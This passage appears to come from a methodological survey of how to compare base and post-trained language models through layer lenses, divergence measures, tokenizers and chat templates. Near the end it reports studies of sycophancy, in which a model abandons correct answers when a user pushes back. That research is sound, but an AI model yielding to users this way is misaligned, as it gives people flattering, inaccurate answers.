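Reinforcement learning seems to have the same effect. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token in Pythia 2.8B's replies fell steadily over training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO, a common algorithm, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more confident in its answers while narrowing the gap in probability between correct and incorrect ones. The size of the effect is less predictable. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*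 (2025) found larger reductions in entropy for larger instruction-tuned models, but not in every model family. Measuring the entropy of both endpoints is therefore safer than assuming a correction.

Sharpening can bias other depth measures in the opposite direction. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a token's "collapse depth" as the first layer where the entropy of the logit-lens distribution falls to a threshold, so the measure needs no endpoint. With a threshold of 0.3 nats, B reaches it because its final entropy is 0.06, but A never does because its final entropy is 0.61. By this measure only the sharper model settles, whereas by KL to the endpoint it settles later than the flatter one.

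### How much the choice of distance matters

Chen and colleagues give an unusually direct test of how fragile such measures are. They generated many answers to competition mathematics problems with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, sorted the answers into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens, and correlated that share with accuracy. They then repeated the analysis with two other distances:

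| Distance between layer and endpoint | Correlation on AIME 2025 | Correlation on HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL(endpoint ‖ layer) | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| One minus cosine | 0.633 | 0.172 |

On the first set of problems, late settling correlates with correct answers under one distance and with wrong answers under another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the numerical instability of KL. The threshold probably contributes too, because they kept it at 0.5 for all three distances. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, while KL has no upper limit, so a threshold of 0.5 is lenient for Jensen–Shannon and can be strict for KL. Each correlation is also computed from only five points.

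Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B at its low, medium and high reasoning levels, which differ only in the system prompt. The low level had the highest share of deep-thinking tokens and the high level the lowest, even though the high level was more accurate. Since the weights were identical, training can't explain the difference. They suggest that longer chains of reasoning spread the work over more tokens, and they warn that the measure may not be comparable across models or modes. The mix of words could be a simpler contributor. In their example, function words and set phrases settle early, while numbers after an operator settle late, so an answer with more connecting prose would score lower.

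A threshold can also leave too little room for a difference to appear. Yauw and colleagues found that their stricter version classed so many tokens as late-settling that it didn't discriminate well on its own. If nearly all tokens count as late in the base model, post-training can hardly raise that share.

### The convergence gap in six pairs of models

*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate late settling from a sharper endpoint. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models: DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Its metric is KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_L), the KL direction that grows without limit in the two-endpoint example.

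With a tuned lens, the instruction-tuned curves were higher through much of the network in all six families. Zhou interprets a larger late gap as a sign that the model is "still changing its mind". These curves alone can't support that, because a sharper final prediction would also raise them. The base and instruction-tuned curves also come from different sets of tokens. The Mistral curves used about 1.38 million token positions for the base model and 0.50 million for the instruction-tuned one, and the counts for Gemma, OLMo and Qwen also differ considerably.

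Zhou therefore added controls. For the endpoint-matched comparison, Zhou matched token positions across the base and tuned models by final confidence (the top token's probability), entropy, and margin between the top two tokens, then compared the late gaps again. Two further checks make no explicit comparison with the endpoint.

| Check | Tuned minus base | Artifact it removes | Artifacts it leaves |
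|---|---|---|---|
| Late KL after matching, logit lens | +0.425 nats | Differences in the endpoint's confidence, entropy and margin | Selection of tokens, differences among unlikely tokens, lens errors |
| Late KL after matching, tuned lens | +0.762 nats | The same, plus constant offsets and drift between layers | Selection of tokens, and a lens that itself depends on the endpoint |
| Divergence between adjacent layers | +0.052 | Direct comparison with the endpoint, and differences in the preceding text | A longer path to a sharper endpoint, lens errors |
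| Later changes of the top token | +0.203 | The same, plus uniform sharpening | Near-ties, lens errors |

All four 95 percent intervals exclude zero, so chance variation between prompts is an unlikely explanation.

The paper describes its endpoint-free checks in two incompatible ways. The methods section presents them as comparisons between the base and tuned models' distributions at the same layer, on the same preceding tokens. The results table and the appendix instead list the Jensen–Shannon divergence between adjacent layers and the number of later changes in the top token. Zhou almost certainly computed the measures in the table and appendix, because the table gives signed differences and Zhou concludes from them that the tuned model has more movement left. A divergence between two models at one layer is never negative and can't show which model has more movement left.

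In the two-endpoint example, comparing the models at the same layer would expose the artifact, because the divergence would be zero. Measuring movement between adjacent layers would not expose it, because B has to move further to reach its final prediction.

### What matching can do to the sample

Matching is a sensible response to a sharper endpoint, but it conditions on something that the training itself changed. An invented example shows how this can produce a delay. Suppose text contains three kinds of token, and that each kind settles at the same layer in both models:

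| Kind of token | Base model's final confidence | Tuned model's final confidence | Settling layer in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.95 | 0.99 | 20 |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 0.95 | 24 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.70 | 28 |

Both models settle at the same layer on each token. But matching tokens by confidence pairs the base model's routine tokens with the tuned model's moderate ones at 0.95 confidence, and the base model's moderate tokens with the tuned model's hard ones at 0.70. In each pair, the tuned model settles four layers later. The base model's hard tokens and the tuned model's routine ones have no match, so they are excluded.

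Zhou reports that at least 79.6 percent of positions were matched, and that after matching, the groups' averages on the matched quantities differed by at most 0.057 standard deviations. These figures show that the endpoints are well matched, but not that the matched tokens are equally difficult or typical of either model. Matching only positions with the same preceding text would help, as would reporting which kinds of token were left unmatched.

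Confidence, entropy and margin also can't fully describe a distribution over a whole vocabulary. Suppose a layer decodes to (0.7, 0.199, 0.1, 0.001), and two endpoints both give the first token 0.9 and the second about 0.099. One endpoint gives the third token 0.001 and the fourth 0.000001, and the other reverses those two values. The endpoints match exactly on all three measures, but KL(layer ‖ endpoint) is 0.43 nats for the first and 1.11 for the second. The difference of 0.68 is larger than Zhou's matched gap with the logit lens, and it comes entirely from two tokens that the models would almost never produce.

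This may explain the published gap, but nobody has shown that it does. One could check by recomputing the gap with Jensen–Shannon divergence, or after merging all tokens outside the endpoint's top 100 into one category.

Zhou's supplementary results suggest that more than half of the original gap goes away once the endpoints are similarly sharp. The study ran the same fixed text, written by the tuned models, through both checkpoints of four model families. Matching cut the gap from 1.181 to 0.548 nats when the tuned model had its chat template and from 0.549 to 0.202 nats when it didn't.

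On text written by the base models, matching removed almost all of the gap, which fell from 0.610 to 0.025 nats with the template and from 0.429 to 0.012 without it. Both matched intervals included zero. Zhou treats this result cautiously because the matched groups were less well balanced, differing by up to 0.155 standard deviations. That caution is reasonable, but the interval without the template (−0.040 to 0.064) lies entirely below the one for tuned-model text (0.158 to 0.247). The delay that remains after matching therefore seems to depend on which model wrote the text, and it is too early to treat it as a general property of instruction-tuned weights.

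### Why the tuned lens isn't an independent check

The gap appears with both the logit lens and the tuned lens, so an error specific to the logit lens is less likely to explain it. But the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so post-training can change both the lens and the prediction used as the reference. If a lens trained separately for the post-trained model fit that model's predictions less well, the gap would be larger regardless of what the layer contained.

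Belrose and colleagues also trained their lens to minimize KL in the opposite direction from the one Zhou reports. A lens that gives (0.6, 0.4) when the endpoint is (0.99, 0.01) has a training loss of 0.46, but its gap on Zhou's metric is 1.18 nats. The lens may have learned to spread its probability because the layer does not determine the answer, and the training loss penalizes that spread much less than Zhou's metric does. This might help explain why the matched gap is larger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, though testing it would require computing both directions on the same tokens.

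The logit lens may be preferable here despite its known errors. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses it because the study is about how close a layer is to a state from which the output head can read the answer directly, whereas a tuned lens estimates what the layer's state will become after further processing. These are different meanings of "settled", and a comparison of checkpoints should specify which one it uses.

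The choice of lens can shift the apparent timing by several layers. In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens reached 16 percent accuracy on the next token at layer 5, counting from zero. The logit lens reached only 11 percent at layer 6 and passed 16 percent at layer 7. Both lenses ended at 39 percent, since nothing remained to correct at the last layer.

### What remains in the endpoint-free checks

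The endpoint can affect a measure even when the formula leaves it out. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a metric, so the steps between successive layers must add up to at least the direct distance from the starting layer to the endpoint. In the two-endpoint example, that distance is 0.07 for A and 0.38 for B. If both models have the same number of layers left, the minimum average step is therefore larger for B. A sharper endpoint alone could produce more divergence between adjacent layers.

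Counting later changes in the top token controls better for sharpness. Uniform sharpening doesn't reorder the tokens, so it adds no changes. In the example, the count is zero for both models. Zhou's difference of 0.203, or about one additional change for every five positions, is therefore the strongest of the four results.

A measure taken relative to the model's own final prediction still depends on the lens. If a lens reads the tuned model's middle layers less accurately, it may give a series of spurious top tokens before the right one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that, on the same activations, very common words dominated the top predictions of early layers with the tuned lens but were a minority with the logit lens. The study also retrained its tuned lens with common words artificially more or less frequent in the updates, to test whether the lens's training had caused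 this pattern. The same kind of retraining would be worth doing for both checkpoints before comparing their counts.

Near-ties also cause changes in the top token. If two spellings of a word have almost equal probability, tiny shifts can swap them several times. Counting a change only when the new top token leads by some minimum margin would reduce this, but a fixed margin in probability makes the count depend on the sharpness of the distribution again. Reporting the count at several margins is safer.

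The inputs also differed despite the shared history. Zhou's main comparison used chat templates for the tuned models but not for the base models, so the templates could have affected any of the four results.

### Putting both models on the same ruler

Crossing the endpoints exposes the basic error more directly than matching does. An analyst runs the same tokens through both checkpoints and measures each model's layer against both endpoints. For A and B, this gives:

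| KL(layer ‖ endpoint), in nats | A's endpoint | B's endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A's layer | 0.02 | 1.18 |
| B's layer | 0.02 | 1.18 |

The rows are identical, so the layers don't differ and the whole gap comes from the endpoints. If B's layer were (0.4, 0.6) and both models ended at (0.7, 0.3), A's row would be 0.02 and B's would be 0.19 against either endpoint, which would be evidence of a difference at the layer. The design needs models with the same vocabulary. The lens problems from the earlier comparisons also remain, so ideally one would cross the lenses too.

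Comparing one model's layers with another model's final prediction is harder to interpret when the two models produce different content. If a base model continues a harmful request and its descendant refuses, the base model's layers will be far from the descendant's final prediction at any depth. That distance reflects the change in content and is little evidence of the depth at which either model's prediction forms.

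Rescaling is a simpler control for sharpness. Dividing B's final scores by 5.4 changes its final prediction to (0.7, 0.3), and the gap disappears. With a real vocabulary, an analyst could choose one temperature for the whole dataset that equalizes the two models' average final entropy, then recompute every distance. This keeps all the tokens, so it avoids the selection that matching introduces. However, it corrects only an overall sharpening. If a descendant became confident on some tokens and uncertain on others, its distances for the two groups would still be on different scales.

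Real text can also serve as a common reference. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) finds that the log-likelihood of text, measured at each layer, rises with depth. Two checkpoints can be compared on this scale because the correct next token is the same for both. But instruction tuning often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the tuned model may have lower log-likelihoods at every layer even if it settles on its final prediction no later.

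A narrower measure follows only two chosen tokens. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) uses the difference between two tokens' scores, read through one shared output head, at the first position where the base and tuned models prefer different tokens. Changes in other tokens' scores do not affect this measure, and neither model's final prediction serves as its zero point. However, the result applies only to those two tokens, at a position selected because the models disagree there.

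## Different tokenizers

Most of the comparisons so far assume that both models receive the same tokens. This is usually true of a base model and its descendants. Models from different developers usually receive different tokens for the same text, because each model has its own tokenizer, the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens from the model's vocabulary.

### One sentence cut in two ways

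Suppose two models read "Protests in 1989 spread quickly" and their tokenizers cut it like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Protests | in | 1989 | spread | quickly | |
| Model B | Protests | in | 198 | 9 | spread | quickly |

From position 4 onwards, the same position number refers to different text under the two tokenizers. A similarity score that pairs activations by position would compare "spread" with "9", and could be low even if both models process each word the same way.

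Pairing the last tokens of each word is better, but A's "1989" and B's "9" are still not equivalent. A starts from an embedding of the whole number, while B starts from an embedding of the digit 9 and has to bring in "198" through attention. Their early layers can therefore differ a lot even if their later layers hold the same information.

Per-token averages also change with the tokenizer. If both models give the sentence a total surprisal of 30 bits, A averages 6 bits per token and B averages 5, although neither predicts the text better. Dividing by the sentence's 31 bytes gives 0.97 bits per byte for both. This corrects for the number of tokens but doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 54 tokenizers and found that, in every language, bits per byte varied more between tokenizers than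 between training seeds. The ranking of tokenizers also differed between languages, so no single correction factor would work.

KL divergence has a more basic problem, since it needs two distributions over the same outcomes. After "Protests in", "1989" is a single token for A, while B's token "198" covers every year from 1980 to 1989. B's probability for "1989" is its probability for "198" multiplied by its probability for "9" after that. This calculation works for one given continuation, but it doesn't produce a full distribution to compare with A's.

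### A shared tokenizer with untrained tokens

Two checkpoints can share a tokenizer even though only one of them has learned all its tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B base model has zero weights for the tokens that mark the end of a turn and the edges of a header in chats, although the instruction-tuned version uses them. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* is a copy of the base model that repairs these weights. According to a conference summary from AI Engineer, the reserved special tokens are also untrained.

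If an analyst gives both checkpoints a chat-formatted prompt, the base model's residual stream starts at zero at each of these chat markers. Its first attention block then can't favor some earlier tokens over others, so it averages over the text so far. The tuned model has a trained vector there, so a large difference at the marker may mostly reflect the base model's missing embedding.

A zero column in the unembedding causes a similar problem, because it gives its token a score of exactly 0 in every context. This is harmless if ordinary tokens have scores around 20. But adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so a model can work just as well with scores that are all strongly negative. An untrained token then has the highest probability in almost every context. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* describes models that gave newly added words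 a probability of about 1 after most texts for this reason. A KL divergence between such a model and its descendant would mostly reflect the new token's probability.

In the repaired Llama model, each untrained row is the average of all the others. The score of such a token is therefore the average of the other scores, so its probability is at most 1/(V + 1), where V is the number of other tokens. However, the repaired model differs slightly from the original checkpoint.

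Another option is to drop the added tokens from both distributions and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This can fail badly at the end of a reply. If the tuned model gives the end-of-turn marker a probability of 0.95, rescaling multiplies every other probability by 20, and the comparison is then between tokens the model would rarely produce. An analyst should report how much probability is removed at each position by dropping the tokens.

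Developers sometimes also add ordinary words to a descendant's vocabulary, which changes how its tokenizer splits the same text. *Token Distillation* (2025) trains a new word's embedding so that the model behaves as it did when the word was split into several tokens. An embedding trained this way should distort a comparison less than a random one. Listing the embedding rows that are zero or exist in only one checkpoint is easy and identifies most of these cases before the comparison starts.

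### Comparing at shared boundaries

Both tokenizers in the example have a boundary after each of the five words. An analyst can compare the models at those points and skip the extra boundary inside "1989". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, automated this for two pairs of models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their procedure goes through both token sequences together:

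1. Compare the text of the next token in each model.
2. If the texts match, keep both activations and move on.
3. If they don't, add another token to the side with the shorter text and compare again.
4. Once the texts match, keep only the activation of the last token on each side.

For "1989", which is one token for A and two ("198" and "9") for B, the procedure keeps A's activation at "1989" and B's at "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million such pairs to train a joint feature dictionary (a crosscoder). They say only that they hope the last token captures the whole span. This is plausible in the middle layers, where they worked, but less so in early layers, where B may not yet have combined "198" with "9".

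The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 texts for one pair of models and 991 for the other. When alignment fails, the procedure discards the rest of the text. Most of the failures were in conversations, often because of curly quotation marks, emoji or other unusual characters, so an audit of chat behavior could lose more data than the overall failure rate suggests.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) extended the method to four tokenizers. Of 4 million aligned spans, 93.0 percent were a single token in all four models, and the aligned positions made up 91 to 93 percent of each model's tokens. Only nine text chunks failed, seven because of Khmer, Hebrew or Lao words and two because of 17-digit strings. But the texts were educational web pages in English, so a multilingual corpus would probably lose more. The extended method also skips special tokens and pure whitespace, as the original did,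 so it can't detect changes at the markers between turns or in code indentation.

Ognev and colleagues also store each boundary as a character position in the source text. They can then add a fifth model without changing the data for the first four, and leave out only the positions the new model can't match.

Tokenizer differences can affect the comparison even with perfect alignment. Model B may need a feature for "last piece of a year" that model A doesn't, and in a crosscoder this could look like a difference in the models' knowledge. An analyst should check whether a feature that seems exclusive to one model fires mainly on text that the two tokenizers split differently.

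### Averaging over words or sentences

Averaging activations over a longer stretch of text avoids the need to match tokens. *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) does this for two code models with different vocabularies. It feeds both models the same code, averages each layer's activations over the whole sample, and fits a linear map between the averages.

Averaging over tokens hides where a difference arose. If training changed the activation at one token in a hundred, that token contributes only 1 percent of the average. Words that the tokenizer splits into more tokens also get more weight. In the example sentence, the year makes up one fifth of A's average and one third of B's. Averaging within each word first, and then over words, gives every word equal weight.

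Matching the number of tokens does not rule out tokenization as a cause of differences in features. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compares a Gemma model's features for the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic script. The two versions differed by only one or two tokens on average, and the difference in length had almost no correlation with the overlap in features (r = 0.055). The paper concludes that this rules out tokenization as an explanation, which seems too strong because two sentences can have the same number of tokens but different token boundaries.

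A more direct control is to vary the tokenization within one model. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) takes the 1,000 most common English words, samples 50 tokenizations of each, and measures how far the last token's activation moves from its usual value at each layer. An analyst could use this distance as a baseline for differences between models, though it would probably overstate the effect of tokenization, since models rarely see words split in unusual ways.

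### Restricting the comparison to shared strings

Another fix is to keep only strings that are a single token in every model. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave models the same token twice and recorded which next token each model predicted as most likely. Token numbers aren't comparable across vocabularies, so Zúñiga matched tokens by their text. Of 4,090 candidate strings, 3,471 were single tokens in all twelve models of the first experiment.

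Adding one model with a vocabulary of 30,000 mostly non-Latin tokens cut the shared set from 3,471 strings to 152. This reduces precision, but the bigger problem is that a result for the 152 strings may not hold for the other 96 percent. The remaining strings are those that very different tokenizers all store whole, presumably short and common ones. If the average similarity changes after a model is added, a researcher can't tell whether the new model or the new set of strings caused it. Recomputing the old models' scores on the 152 strings would separate the two effects. Using a different shared set for each pair of models keeps more strings, but then the scores for different pairs are based on different strings.

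The same restriction makes it possible to compute a KL divergence. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, needed one to train a student model on the predictions of a teacher with another tokenizer. At positions where one student token and one teacher token cover the same text, they restrict each distribution p to the shared vocabulary S and rescale it:

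p̄(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v), where the sum runs over all v in S

In three teacher-student pairs of models, the vocabularies overlapped by only 39 to 65 percent, yet 86 to 97 percent of the student's tokens matched a teacher token one to one. The pair with the smallest overlap had the most matches. Vocabulary overlap therefore poorly predicts how much text two models can be compared on. At the matched positions, shared tokens accounted for an average of about 99 percent or more of each model's probability.

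An average that high can hide positions where the comparison fails. Suppose that, after "Protests in", both models give "Paris" and "1989" a probability of one half each. B has no token for "1989" and starts it with "198". A also has a "198" token but gives it almost no probability here, because its tokenizer writes "1989" as one token. Restricting the comparison to shared tokens then leaves A with a probability of 1 for "Paris", while B still has one half each for "Paris" and "198". KL(A‖B) is 1 bit, although the models make the same prediction. A sign of this problem is that A kept only half of its probability under the restriction.

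Hou and colleagues also tried to use text whose tokens didn't match one to one, by comparing the total probability each model gave to a span. Adding this comparison to the training lowered accuracy in all 18 settings, by 0.27 to 1.20 percentage points. The result concerns one training method, but it is a reason not to pool span probabilities with single-token divergences as if they measured the same thing.

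### Choosing test items and screening models

Researchers can also avoid favoring one tokenizer when they write the test. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random passphrase in long passages and asked four models to find it. Bayram first specified each item as plain text and a relative position, without using a tokenizer, and then kept only the items whose length in tokens was valid for every model, so all four answered the same questions.

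This favors text that no tokenizer splits into too many tokens. Identical text can also be a different task for different models, because these models encode position by counting tokens, and the passphrase might be 3,000 tokens back for one model and 3,600 for another.

Some models don't suit a given test. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) screened several models' tokenizers before using Jacobian lenses to follow the names of 20 languages through the models. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "Spanish" with and without a space before it, and the form with the space is the one that continues a sentence. On one checkpoint, the score was 0 out of 36 with one form and 10 out of 36 with the other.

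| Model | Language names that are one token | Separate tokens with and without the space |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gemma-4-31B-it | 20 of 20 each | yes |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 7 of 20 | no |

The Mistral tokenizer strips the leading space, so a score for "Spanish" in that model covers the word both with and without the space. In the other four models, it covers only the form used as a continuation. The same code would have measured different things, so Mazaheri excluded the Mistral model. The screen also ruled out any task with a number as its answer, because Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary has no single token for a digit with a space before it.

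### Model family or tokenizer?

Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, along with much of their architecture and training data. When Vera Zúñiga extended the comparison to 19 models with seven groups of tokenizers, belonging to the same family raised agreement by 0.20 and sharing a tokenizer raised it by 0.12. These figures overlap because many pairs of models share both, though family appears to matter more. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges being unable to rule out a contribution from the tokenizer. Bayram found that one statistic of the attention heads pointed in opposite directions in Qwen and OLMo, but four models were too few to tell whether architecture, data or tokenizer was responsible.

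A tokenizer can also change what a model learns. In an experiment with six-digit addition, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that a model whose tokenizer cut numbers into groups of three digits learned to represent their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. A model whose tokenizer kept most of the numbers whole learned no such pattern. The difference between these two models is real, so no method for aligning their representations should remove it. It would be a mistake, though, to attribute it to another difference between the models, such as their safety training.

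Separating these causes requires models that differ only in their tokenizers. *TokSuite* (2025) moves towards this by giving tokens with the same text the same starting embedding in every model, so differences in initialization don't obscure the tokenizer's effect.

### When a result carries over

A per-token result can be compared directly across tokenizers if it meets four conditions:

- The two positions end at the same character of the same text.
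- Any token that the analyst scores is a single token in both vocabularies, in the same form, including the leading space.
- For a comparison of distributions, both models put nearly all their probability on shared strings at the positions in question.
- The result holds when the analyst keeps only text that both tokenizers cut identically.

If one of these fails, it is safer to measure a contrast within each model and compare the contrasts. For example, an analyst could measure how much post-training changed the entropy in a Llama model and in a Qwen model, then check whether it fell in both, without comparing a Llama entropy with a Qwen one. Within each model, both sides of the contrast should have the same tokens at the measured position.

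The direction of such a contrast is easier to compare across models than its size. Mazaheri compared how visible a language's name was in the lens when the model had to work out the language and when the prompt supplied a value to use instead. The name was more visible in the first case in all four models that passed the screen. By percentile rank, the difference was largest in gemma-4-31B-it (0.086, against 0.035 to 0.050 in the others), but on a scale that distinguishes better between the top ranks, it was smallest there (0.17, against 1.31 to 1.54).

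## Chat templates and the text a model is given

A base model and its descendants usually share a tokenizer, but they often still receive different tokens. Developers train chat models on conversations wrapped in a chat template, the special tokens and layout that mark who is speaking. A base model normally gets plain text instead. The table counts the tokens for the question "What is the capital of France?" in both forms, using a layout like that of Llama 3 models:

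| Part of the prompt | Raw text | Chat prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 1 | 1 |
| Header naming the user, with a blank line | 0 | 4 |
| The question | 7 | 7 |
| End-of-turn marker | 0 | 1 |
| Header naming the assistant, with a blank line | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 17 |

Researchers often compare activations at the last token, where the model predicts the start of its reply. In the raw prompt this token is a question mark, and in the chat prompt it is the blank line after the word "assistant". A model might continue the raw prompt with another quiz question but the chat prompt with an answer, so the two activations would differ even within a single model.

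### Crossing checkpoints with templates

Researchers usually run the base model on raw text and the post-trained model on text formatted with its chat template, so both the weights and the input differ. The full design runs both models in both formats. In the table below, B is the base model, D is the post-trained model, and the invented scores measure how strongly a middle layer represents danger in a harmful request.

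| Invented case | B raw | B chat | D raw | D chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training matters in either format | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The template matters in either model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Training taught a response to the template | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The usual comparison sees only the first and last columns, so it gives a difference of 0.6 in all three cases. The other cells separate them:

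| Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| D raw − B raw | Effect of training on raw text |
| D chat − B chat | Effect of training on templated text |
| B chat − B raw | Effect of the template before training |
| D chat − D raw | Effect of the template after training |
| (D chat − B chat) − (D raw − B raw) | How much training changed the response to the template |

The last quantity, the interaction, is 0.6 when training taught the model to respond to the template and zero in the other two cases. This learned response is a real effect of training, but an analyst who gave both models raw text would miss it. An analyst who tested every combination except the base model with the template couldn't tell it apart from an effect the template has on any model.

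### Why no cell is neutral

Most base models were not trained to use a chat template. The Llama 3 8B base model, as the previous section described, lacks trained embeddings for some of the template's markers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report that Qwen3-1.7B-Base couldn't handle chat-template tokens, so they gave it raw prompts and gave the post-trained version templated ones. Words about the philosophy of mind, such as "consciousness", appeared in less than about 9 percent of the base model's replies and in 25 to 34 percent of the post-trained model's. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of post-training from that of the prompt format.

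*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) argues that format can't be crossed with training stage because base models don't follow chat templates. It therefore describes its contrasts between base and post-trained models as joint estimates of training and format. That description is right, but studies of activations can cross the two. An analyst can feed a base model a templated prompt and a fixed reply and record its activations, even if the model would never produce a sensible reply itself.

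A chat model doesn't always perform worse on raw text, even though that format is unfamiliar to it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that all six models tested were less accurate on mathematics prompts with the chat template than on the same prompts without it. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model performs best in its own format.

One compromise is to describe the conversation in ordinary words. For Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks trained chat tokens, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses a short text that introduces a user and an assistant. Another compromise is to give both models a plain prompt with worked examples, but the examples can affect the models unequally. When *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used examples that emphasized one kind of answer, base models shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points and instruction-tuned models by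 3 to 4.

### What changes when researchers toggle the template

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, each with and without the chat template. They measured how well each model's token probabilities predicted people's decisions in games such as bargaining. When each model received its usual format (raw text for base models, the template for post-trained ones), the base model won 213 of 235 valid comparisons, or 9.7 wins for every loss. The ratio fell to 5.0 when both models received raw text and to 5.3 when both received the template.

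The study concludes that the advantage comes from the weights, not the format. The direction of the result supports this, but its size clearly depended on the format. Selection may also explain part of the fall, because the study excluded pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the possible decisions, so different pairs may have passed this filter in different formats.

Two other studies also found that the template changed the size of a difference between models but not its direction. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ordering of answers more than their base models did in both formats, but the template greatly increased the margin for two of them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared instruction-tuned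 models before and after distillation in the chat format. The distilled models gave in to harmful requests more often both with and without the template, but the size of the increase differed.

The direction isn't always stable. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight pairs of models about themselves and ran every cell except the templated base model. Another language model then judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or a claim to experience, such as "I feel". The table gives the share of replies with each:

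| Kind of statement | Base, raw | Tuned, raw | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Claim to experience | 0.055 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

In the usual comparison, post-training reduced claims to experience from 5.5 percent of replies to 1 percent, but on raw text it made them almost three times as common. Disclaimers rose by 0.41 in total, of which 0.24 came from the change in weights, measured on raw text, and 0.17 from adding the template.

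Maczan also found a direction in the activations of three tuned models that raised the rate of disclaimers. Adding it without the template raised the rate to at least the templated level. In Llama 8B, for example, the rate rose from 0.33 to 0.53, compared with 0.52 under the template. Adding one fixed vector can therefore imitate the template's effect on this behavior. The random control was less clean in Qwen 7B, where adding a random direction of the same length lowered the rate by 25 percentage points.

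### Sycophancy and matched phrasing

A prompt's wording can be as unfamiliar to a base model as the chat template. Chen, Ying and colleagues (*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, 2026) studied why a model drops a correct answer when a user states a wrong one. In their main experiment, the user says "I believe the answer is" and names an option. A base model may not know that "I" means a user and "you" means the model, since post-training establishes that convention. So when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version, they used "The answer is" for both models but kept the chat template for the tuned one.

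One study measured each attention head's effect by copying the head's output from a run where the model answered correctly into a run where its answer had changed, then checking how far this restored the original answer. Late heads, which retrieve the answer, had almost the same effects in the base and tuned models, with a regression slope of 1.01. The slope was 1.33 for early heads, which carry the stated opinion. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, though choosing heads by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates that gap.

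Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified the heads that carry opinions. The chat template is unlikely to have affected all heads, since the late heads remained stable. But the template marks the opinion as a user's message, which could strengthen the early heads in particular. Running the tuned model on raw text with the same wording would test whether it does.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ran the full design on 13 checkpoints. They asked multiple-choice questions and ended every prompt with "Answer:". In the chat format, they placed this word at the start of the assistant's reply, so they measured both formats at the same word. The template neither created nor removed sycophancy, but it accounted for part of the extra confidence of the tuned Qwen2.5 and Mistral models.

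Their experiment with a second message shows what can go wrong when a base model is given a chat template. After a correct answer, the researchers sent "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", using the template for every checkpoint. Base models mostly gave up 20 percent of their answers or fewer, whereas released models gave up more than half of the answers they held with low confidence. OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter, so the researchers had to exclude it.

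A base model might keep its answer because it doesn't process text with chat markers as a conversation. However, when the second message named another option, the Llama base model switched to it about half the time, so the message clearly affected its answer. Presenting the objection in a plain-text dialogue would help determine whether the markers are why a base model keeps its answer.

### Replaying the same reply through several cells

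If each model generates its own reply, the texts soon diverge, and later activations differ partly because the words differ. Fixed-history replay avoids this by feeding every checkpoint the same sequence of tokens. Zhou used it to test whether the convergence gap, the distance from a layer's decoded prediction to the endpoint, depends on the template.

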